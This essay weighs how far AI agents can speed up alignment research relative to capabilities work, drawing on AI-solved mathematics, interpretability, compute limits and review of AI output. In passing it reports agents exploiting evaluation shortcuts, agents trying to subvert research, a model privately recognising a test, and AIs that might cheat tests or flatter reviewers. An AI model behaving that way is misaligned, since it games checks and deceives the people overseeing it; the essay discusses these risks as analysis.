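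All this could still add up to very little extra progress if the bottlenecks are elsewhere. METR tried to measure the total effect at Anthropic by spending 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its report is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

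Even the top of that range is far below the fiftyfold gain in the number of methods tried, and the range concerns capabilities, not alignment.

### Designing the score

Before either Anthropic experiment began, people had turned a worry about AI into a number that a computer could calculate. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without merely learning to beat the test.

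The time people spend building and repairing evaluations could limit how much agents shorten a project. Suppose an alignment project takes 90 days, with people spending 30 on building a good evaluation and 60 on looking for a method that does well on it. If agents do the search in two days, the project takes 32 days and is 2.8 times as fast. If the agents find a shortcut, and the team needs ten days to repair the evaluation and two more to run the search again, the project takes 44 days and is about twice as fast.

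The repairs had to be made one at a time, because each had to wait for the previous failure. The researchers in April had removed every exploitable pattern they could think of, and learned what they had missed only by watching the agents exploit it. Faster agents shorten each round by finding the flaws sooner, but people then have to recognize that a high score comes from a trick, which gets harder as the tricks become more subtle.

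Chen and colleagues also note that researchers have to choose and adapt benchmarks for each model, because tasks that reveal a fault in a weak model become too easy for a stronger one. Some faults have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too rare in earlier models for anyone to build one. Other faults may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Half an hour of training and a quick test would then no longer be enough to try an idea, and the agents could not test 150 ideas in a weekend. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would keep improving in that case but fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

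*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Demitri Africa, 2026), published a month before the April results, placed the bottleneck at an even earlier stage of research. Africa divides alignment research into carrying out specified work, open-ended technical work, formalization, and strategic judgment. Formalization means turning a vague concern into a precise question, for example by defining deceptive alignment precisely enough that one could write a test for it and be confident that it tests the right thing. Africa expected AI to automate nearly all of the specified work within 6 to 12 months, but to make formalization only about twice as productive over the next 18 months. Agents can suggest many definitions, but somebody has to judge which one captures the original concern.

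The experiments support the first half of that forecast and don't test the second. Africa admitted that there was little quantitative evidence on formalization, and knew of no good benchmark for it. Without one, agents can't practice formalization by the method that worked so well in both studies.

AI might still help to build the evaluations. Chen and colleagues propose a system that generates a realistic test for a newly discovered fault from a few examples, and another that learns from past generations of models to predict which faults the next one will have. Wen and colleagues have the more ambitious hope that agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works in every field, which developers could use to train AI systems to judge research that has no clear score. But checking that the method works on such research would require a reliable judgment to compare it with, and hard-to-supervise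 tasks lack one.

### Tracking whether alignment keeps up

The experiments show what agents can do on a prepared problem, not whether alignment research as a whole is catching up with capabilities research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) found little data on whether AI raises productivity more or less on safety teams than on other teams. They recommend that companies test AI separately on safety and capabilities research and ask staff in both areas how much faster they work with AI. Randomized trials comparing people and AI on research tasks would provide better evidence but take much more effort.

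They also want companies to track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to do more checking, or widen it by producing more work to check while companies employ fewer people who understand the details. Useful signs include how researchers divide their time, which high-stakes decisions involve AI, what AI agents have permission to do, and how often those agents try to subvert the research.

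Anthropic has started to publish a few such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" work if it completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The index does not show whether Claude's share of alignment work increased proportionately.

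Such measurements are also becoming harder to make. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found this even for the abilities of publicly available models, which outsiders can test as often as they like. Of the measures Chan and colleagues suggest companies use to track oversight, the most laborious is reviewing finished work to find out how well its oversight worked.

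## Whether new theory can be produced in parallel

Soares took his examples of concepts that developed slowly and serially from mathematics and theoretical physics. In 2026, AI settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so mathematics is the closest thing to a test of his claim. Mathematicians search for proofs of statements that have already been written down, and they also invent the concepts that let people state a problem and see how to attack it. Alignment theory needs both kinds of work, but the 2026 results are much better evidence about searching for proofs than about inventing concepts.

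### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents answered it in about 88 hours by proving that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force.

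The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Over 88 hours, that makes 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent working around the clock. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours. The true total is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through.

Some of the work did happen in sequence. The agents also tried easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Nearly 100 agents needed about 50 hours to show that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after this, and gave the agents the Euler proof to build on. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the first ones, about 38 hours remained for the main problem. OpenAI also used its coding tool to collect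 the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. Afterward, another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it.

By these figures, Navier–Stokes took up to 176 times as many agent-hours as Euler but only 1.8 times as long. This suggests that the search for a proof can use an enormous amount of labor in a few days, but it doesn't give a value for *λ*, since the problems differ and nobody tried Navier–Stokes with a hundred agents. The agents also talked to each other less than Brooks's arithmetic might suggest. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, but those working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, so most pairs can't have exchanged a private message.

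### Thousands of problems at once

In October OpenAI published 722 more papers. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the papers fall into 372 groups. That is a success rate of about 9%. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

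Independent problems are the easiest kind of work to divide, because four thousand agents can take one each without waiting for one another. A long theory is harder to divide if researchers must answer its first question before they can ask the second. A 9% success rate is excellent when any 372 answers will do, but much less useful when a project needs particular ones. If a theory depended on three specific results, each with an independent 9% chance, about one attempt in 1,370 would produce all three. More effort on each problem would presumably improve those odds.

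Other results from the autumn also answered questions already posed. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day. An internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the time this takes must grow essentially as the square of the list's length, but the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves under 2% of the time even if the method has no extra overhead, but any such reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption. The other problem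 is to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, and its exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of it) maps some smaller subspace into itself. The answer is no, and the paper with the counterexample is five pages long.

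In all these cases, the models had a specific statement to prove or disprove, and a computer could check a formal proof. The search clearly got faster, but it is harder to tell whether the models also invented new concepts. The Navier–Stokes case has the best public record on this question.

### Where the Navier–Stokes method came from

"Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the mathematician Diego Córdoba says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo showed that the Euler equations can blow up for a fluid inside a cylinder. Most specialists then followed their approach, which combines computer simulation with a rigorous account of the errors. In his 2021 dissertation, Córdoba's doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead introduced techniques that need no computer. By 2023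 he and Córdoba had used them to produce a blowup in a version of the Euler equations with an outside force, but the force was too irregular to satisfy the terms of the prize.

Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the idea in general terms. Write the equation as

*N*(*u*) = *f*

where *u* is the flow, *f* is the outside force and *N* stands for the laws of motion. Start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying correction to it. The correction changes both the flow and the force needed to produce it. The trick is to choose one that changes the flow a lot and the force very little, then add an even finer correction, and so on forever. In a social media post the same week, Tao (2026) added that the existing flow amplifies each correction exponentially, so that it takes over just before the blowup. In the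 limit the flow becomes singular while the force, if everything works, stays smooth.

The remaining step was to keep the force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic did this for the Euler equations in August 2026, with a great deal of help from AI. OpenAI's agents did it for Navier–Stokes a few weeks later.

Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute how independent the second result was. OpenAI began its project after hearing a rumor that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster says he thinks OpenAI or its agents knew far more about the pair's approach than the company let on. He has also said that almost nobody else was trying to use a smooth outside force, and that a model given only the problem statement wouldn't find that approach within days.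 OpenAI says it gave its agents all four official versions of the problem, including the two with an outside force, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The dispute matters a lot for credit, but less for whether AI can shorten the time it takes to produce theory. On either account, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had introduced the approach years earlier. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that they are the heroes of the story. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. People had spent at least five years on the approach, counting from the dissertation, and the agents completed the last part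 in days.

Nobody knows whether the agents would have thought of the layered construction themselves, because they could read a stored copy of the internet. A developer could test this by training a model only on material from before 2021 and giving it the same problem. If the model came up with something like Martínez-Zoroa's method, that would be far stronger evidence of new theory than the proof itself.

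Later results also rely heavily on existing ideas. On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even without an outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes its strategy as one of the expected ones, which is to find an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies close to it. Scientific American reports that another AI proof combined methods people had already tried and got slightly further with them. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggests that a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people from working on it, and he expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

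The hardest case to judge is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge proved it in November with an internal AI model. The proof is an enormous Lean file with no version written for people. Tao says that, on a very early look, it appears to use the full power of the Langlands program and modern arithmetic geometry, two bodies of theory that people built over decades. It may also contain important new ideas, but mathematicians have to extract its strategy before they can tell.

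### Alignment has no official problem statement

A supporter of automated alignment research can read all this as good news. Problems that generations of specialists had failed to solve were solved within days. If Sutherland is right about reputations, alignment may also look harder than it is because so few people have worked on its theory. Turning a partial method into a complete proof is theoretical work too, and an AI that does it in a weekend has shortened part of the work that must be done in sequence.

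The other reading is that mathematics was unusually well prepared, because Fefferman had written down exactly what would count as an answer. Even so, Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to make sure the statement a computer has checked is the one mathematicians meant. Alignment researchers don't have an agreed statement to check. To prove that a system will never deceive the people overseeing it, they would first need a definition of deception that covers misleading silence but not an honest mistake, and some way to tell what a neural network believes. With the wrong definition, ten thousand agents might produce a valid theorem that has no bearing on whether the system is safe.

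Which reading is closer to the truth depends on how much of theoretical work is search, meaning proving things somebody has already stated, and how much is formalization, meaning finding the right statements. Nobody knows these shares for alignment. Suppose one of Soares's 25-year chunks is 80% search and 20% formalization. If AI made search instantaneous, five years would remain, or two and a half if AI also roughly doubled the productivity of formalization, as Africa expected. With the shares reversed, 20 years would remain, or ten with the doubling.

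In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians not only solve problems but also create concepts, connect separate areas and raise new questions. In their view, an answer becomes a solution only when people can understand the proof and build on it.

But fast search might speed up the invention of concepts indirectly. According to Soares, a field spends years building technical machinery on a slightly wrong idea before somebody sees what is wrong with it. Suppose theorists spend four years working out the consequences of each definition and one year devising a better one. Three rounds take 15 years. If agents can work out the consequences in a week, three rounds take just over three years, even though people still need a year to devise each new definition. This is probably the best argument that the progress in mathematics carries over to alignment.

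Producing new theory in parallel works only if somebody learns from the results. On September 3, days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He regards solving such problems as a "proxy goal" for understanding. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR that they had learned very little from the 166-page paper. In alignment, a correct final theorem might be useful even if nobody understood its proof, because a developer could still apply it. But theorists need to understand the intermediate results, because they must see why one definition failed in order to choose the next.

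### A change of course in interpretability

With time short, some interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have moved from a slow theoretical project to more practical work. Anthropic's team long tried to understand networks completely by breaking them into comprehensible components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult and the practical need has grown. For example, newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading it. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe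 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Both decisions fit Soares's view that some theory won't be ready in time, however many people work on it. But the teams also had more promising things to do, so their decisions don't show that a complete theory needs decades.

One of the newer tools largely avoids the theoretical question by replacing a theory of the model's components with a score that training can improve. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a piece of its internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Better reconstructions earn a higher reward. Nothing directly rewards the descriptions for being true, yet they became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they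 revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Lindsey cautions that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

Others think the original goal is closer than it looked. Researchers had found neurons in an image-recognition network that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence, and that flaws in design and weak tools explain much of the apparent mixing of concepts in the network that had seemed worst affected. With ordinary improvements to the design,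 at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

If Cammarata is right, this is what Soares described: a field built its methods on a subtly wrong idea. But the field didn't have to wait for a new generation to correct it, because Cammarata was among those the original evidence had convinced. Once people can study neurons directly, the work is easy to divide. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire, used AI agents to write the descriptions of individual neurons. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, however, and describing every neuron would not explain a whole network's goals.

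### Ways to divide theoretical work

In one online discussion, people assumed Soares's premise was true and asked how such work could still be divided. The most modest suggestion was to free theorists from everything else by paying people to mow their lawns and experts to answer questions that would otherwise take days of reading. This would make each theorist faster without making the work parallel. A theorist who now spends half the week thinking could at most double that time.

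Another participant proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that about 1% would succeed. This is the many-bets strategy again, with the same minimum time. The participant also suggested a reason why alignment researchers' efforts don't add together. From experience in academia, they estimated a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent researchers see a new problem the same way and get along well enough to make each other more productive.

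Ten researchers form 45 pairs, and by this estimate the chance of at least one good match among them is 4 to 20%, so Soares's handful of separate research programs is about what one should expect. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should include 5 to 25 good matches. A field ten times larger would therefore have about a hundred times as many productive partnerships, if people could find each other. Copies of an AI model readily share the same framing of a problem, but that framing may be wrong.

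OpenAI's approach to Navier–Stokes suggests a method for AI teams. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, had some try to prove what others tried to disprove, started with easier cases and pooled the insights. Alignment theorists could write down many candidate definitions of a concept such as honesty, list the properties a good definition should have, and ask agents to prove or refute that each candidate has them. This might be cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem. At $200 per definition, testing a thousand definitions would cost about $200,000.

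Those ten problems came from fields such as geometry, coding theory and cryptography. Alignment theory has no comparable well-known result produced by AI. Agents could probably rule out many bad definitions by testing them, but theorists would still have to choose which properties to test. A definition of honesty could also pass every test and still omit something people mean by the word.

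## Waiting for experiments and for computing power

Agents can refute a definition of honesty in minutes if the refutation is a short proof. If the refutation requires an experiment on a newly trained model, they have to wait for the training, however fast they think. By the formula in the first section, waiting that makes up only 2% of the original time limits the speedup to a factor of 50, so it matters how long these waits are and whether anyone can shorten them.

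### The length of a training run

A developer trains a model in a long series of small steps. In each step, the chips measure the model's errors on a batch of examples and adjust its weights, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights. Trammell calls this chain of dependent computations the "serial depth" of an experiment. More chips can shorten a run by sharing the work on each batch, or by processing larger batches so that the run needs fewer steps. Both methods eventually stop helping, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging results and a larger batch leads to nearly the same adjustment as a smaller one. Beyond that point, extra chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them.

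Meta's Llama 3 took up to about 90 days to train in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown 40% a year since 2020. If the trend has held, the longest runs of late 2026 last seven or eight months.

That growth should soon stop, because a developer who starts early is stuck with old methods. Suppose that a run must end on a fixed date and lasts *T* years. By Epoch AI's estimates, algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar, so a year's delay makes each day of training about 4.05 times as useful. The value of the whole run is then proportional to

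*T* × 4.05^(−*T*)

which is highest when *T* = 1/ln(4.05), or about 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's own median figure, whose confidence interval runs from 6 to 14 months.

The limit depends on the pace of research. If algorithms improved 20 times as fast, as Greenblatt and Lifland guessed for AutomatedCorp, the limit would fall to about 16 days. Some of the waiting would therefore shrink as AI research accelerated. But new models would arrive much more often, so alignment researchers would have less time to study each one.

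Most alignment experiments are far smaller than this, but they still take time. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used an extra stage of training to make small open models safer, and its experiments took about 15 days on a workstation with four graphics chips. With more workstations, the three sizes of model could have been trained at the same time, but each model would still have had to finish one stage of training before starting the next.

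### Faults that take weeks to appear

Testing an agent is sequential too, because the agent has to see the result of each action before it chooses the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI plans experiments, allowed up to 120 hours for each attempt at a research task. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that agents need to produce more text for tasks that take people longer. An evaluation with a fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so it can understate what a model can do and would miss faults that appear late in a task.

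Running many copies of an AI agent at once can reveal a fault sooner if the fault occurs at random. If it occurs on average once in a thousand hours of operation, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand copies will show it within an hour. But some faults may appear only after an agent has accumulated, for example, three weeks of its own notes, half-finished work and mistakes. Running a thousand copies for a day each would not reveal such a fault.

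Faster chips would reduce the time the agent spends thinking, but not the time it spends waiting for a customer to reply or a delivery to arrive. Researchers could also write three weeks of notes themselves and start the agent from there, but they would have to guess what the notes should contain, and the agent might notice that the history was fake. Faults that appear only when many people use a system can take even longer to find.

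### Models that do not exist yet

Alignment researchers also have to wait for models capable enough to show the faults they want to study. For example, a model can't behave well only during tests unless it can tell a test from real use, so nobody could study that fault in an ordinary model until developers had built one that could tell the difference. Researchers can start earlier by deliberately training a weaker model to show the fault, but they must check later whether the methods they develop for detecting or removing it also work when the fault arises on its own.

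Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that developers can use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, to forecast how strong the model will be at that point. But the loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, where developers teach the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can therefore forecast the loss well and still know little about how the finished model will behave.

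The usual way to avoid the wait is to experiment on small models. Whitfill and Wu point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if researchers can draw accurate conclusions about a frontier model from experiments a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand experiments with the computing power that one full-size experiment would take.

In capabilities research, small models are an unreliable guide to large ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements to training do little or even cause harm in small runs but become more useful as runs grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that pretraining algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over four years,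 those rates compound to 5-fold and 39-fold gains, so a company that tested only small models would have missed most of the improvement.

There is less evidence about alignment. Most of the gains Chen and colleagues reported persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger, but the method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no measurable difference. One participant in the online debate suggested that, below some size, researchers may learn only a tenth as much from an experiment a tenth as large, in which case they would learn no more from ten small experiments than from one large one.

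### Six experiments or three

Suppose an alignment program needs six experiments that take two weeks each, and each depends on the result of the one before. The experiments take twelve weeks whether ten people or ten thousand agents work on them. If people also need a week to analyze each result, the total is 18 weeks. Agents that think 50 times faster would cut each week of analysis to under three and a half hours, and the total to twelve weeks and about 20 hours.

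Better planning could save more time. If the team learned as much from three well-chosen experiments, it would finish in just over six weeks. A developer that plans to release a model eight weeks after training it would then have the results before the release instead of after it.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much computing time planning can save. On eight small problems in AI research, the model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second model wrote the code and ran the experiments one at a time on a single chip. They recruited 24 human experts to do the same job and compared the model with the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts, so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3 times the efficiency,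 the twelve weeks of experiments would shrink to a little over five.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

A company with spare chips can also run experiments before it knows whether it will need them. Suppose each experiment has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next step. The team could run the first experiment and both candidates for the second at the same time. Doing this three times would complete six rounds in six weeks, with nine experiments instead of six. Running all six rounds at once would take two weeks and 63 experiments, or 111,111 experiments if each had ten possible results. The team would also have to list the possible results in advance, and the most important result may be one that nobody expected.

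Savings from planning may be smaller in alignment, where results are harder to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. This could be chance with so few problems. The experts had also been able to see their scores. But if Opus 5.5 also lost half its efficiency, the twelve weeks would shrink only to about ten and a half.

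The models were also less careful than people in one respect. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Skipping repeats saves weeks, but the team may adopt a safety method that only looked better by chance.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

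Adding AI researchers does not add chips for their experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, but the chips running them couldn't run experiments at the same time.

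The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough research labor can make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps progress however much labor is added. At zero, companies need the two in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.

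The table shows the factor by which research effort would grow if a company added researchers but no chips. It assumes that researchers and chips count equally at the start, and it ignores duplicated work.

| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 35 | 330 | no ceiling |

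The 0.7 figure is an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI used the figure as a comparison because it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 when they measured computing power directly, but −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments of nearly frontier size a company could run. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

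The two estimates differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies bought far more computing per employee as its price fell, which looks like substituting computing for labor. But the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and companies did not switch to using more labor instead. Which estimate to use therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

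Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two ratios may define research differently. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not change the elasticity, but it would change if the true ratio shifted over the years. The estimate of 2.58 also fell to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

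The question was still open in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They ask AI companies to publish how much computing power they use for experiments, by field and over time.

Greenblatt and Lifland use another imaginary company, SlowCorp, to argue against a hard ceiling. SlowCorp has as much computing power as an ordinary company but a fifth as many employees, who work 50 times more slowly. They reason that anyone who expects SlowCorp to make much less progress should also expect a company with more and faster researchers to make much more. This does not follow if labor and computing power are complements. With an elasticity of 0.7 and the assumptions in the table, cutting labor 250-fold would reduce research effort about 60-fold, but raising it 250-fold would increase effort only about 4-fold. The AI researchers Forethought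 interviewed also expected the time needed for experiments to limit progress. They guessed that abundant AI labor would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast.

### Does alignment need less computing?

Alignment research could gain on capabilities research if it depended less on computing power. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny expect this to be true of the work that makes AI systems safe to rely on. They describe the effort this work requires as a tax on capabilities research. The tax might be negligible if researchers found a method that kept working as models improved, or it might be ten times the effort spent on capabilities research. They expect the tax to fall if thinking becomes more abundant relative to computing power, and the developer would then need less of a lead over its rivals. They think that AI systems with a good start and about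 a month's lead would probably have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. These are judgments that no measurements support yet.

Anthropic, however, holds that its safety research needs frontier models. A critic in the online debate argued that alignment would then need ever more computing power and lose its advantage. Another participant said they knew of no safety experiment close to the scale of training a frontier model. Capabilities researchers also have to wait for evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

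The best available figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which reports that the company put safety at about 6% of its research and development computing in one week that month. This fits both the view that safety research needs little computing and the view that it simply gets little. If Greenblatt's formula, with its exponent of 0.45 for computing, also holds for safety research, doubling safety's share to 12% would make that research 37% faster. Taking the extra computing from capabilities research would slow capabilities research by only about 3%.

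*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a much larger shift. In its example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computing power. Most of the freed chips go to serving customers, while the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. By the same formula, safety research would become about 1.6 times as fast and capabilities research about 40% slower. Slightly more than half of the change in their relative speed would come from slowing capabilities research.

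## Checking the results and understanding them

When an alignment experiment ends, somebody has to decide whether the result is right and what it means for the safety of real systems. If people do this and need a week to check what agents produce in an hour, faster agents only add to the backlog of unchecked results.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of research and judging the process that produced it. A physicist can test the claims in a new string theory textbook, while someone who knows no string theory can still get some evidence from the authors' reputation and the publisher's peer review. Most real judgments mix the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent. The detail counts as evidence only because the detective doubts that Bob could invent such a good story,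 whereas a superintelligent Bob could.

The same paper needs closer reading if an AI wrote it than if a colleague did. Reviewers can usually assume that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, whereas an AI may have learned to appeal to its reviewers' biases or to cheat on whatever test they use. Leike argued in 2022 that people who can't recognize a good proposal from a model can't recognize one from a human either, but his argument leaves out what reviewers know about the author.

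### Experiments are easier to judge than arguments

How long it takes to check a result depends on the kind of research. Work that aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score, is the easiest to evaluate. In what Carlsmith calls "normal science", reviewers ask vaguer questions, like whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits other data. People have a good record of answering these, because they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, without a result to settle the question, and they often still disagree decades later.

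Carlsmith classifies work as conceptual research based on how others can evaluate it, not how hard the ideas were to invent. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

He classes much of alignment research as normal science, including the finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. Experimenters also have better access to an AI model than neuroscientists have to a brain, and they can repeat tests at computer speed. But choosing which dangers to plan for, or combining many results into a safety assessment, is at least partly conceptual work.

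Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the evaluation of the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice them. He is cautiously optimistic that people can make any conceptual advances needed to build an AI as good at alignment research as the best humans without much AI help.

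One critic replied that ordinary experiments depend on concepts too. The critic had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both measurements would only confirm both numbers. The shorter one is probably the time for a different process, in which the chemical clears the gap between the cells. Carlsmith answered that scientists could test this explanation once an AI had suggested it. That is true, but it doesn't help when the AI overlooks the mistake. People can usually check whether an AI reviewer is right about a missing idea, but they have no easy way to check its report that nothing is missing.

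### Reviewing while the agents keep working

Carlsmith suggests that people could evaluate the agents' work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem, so slow human review would not have to hold up the research.

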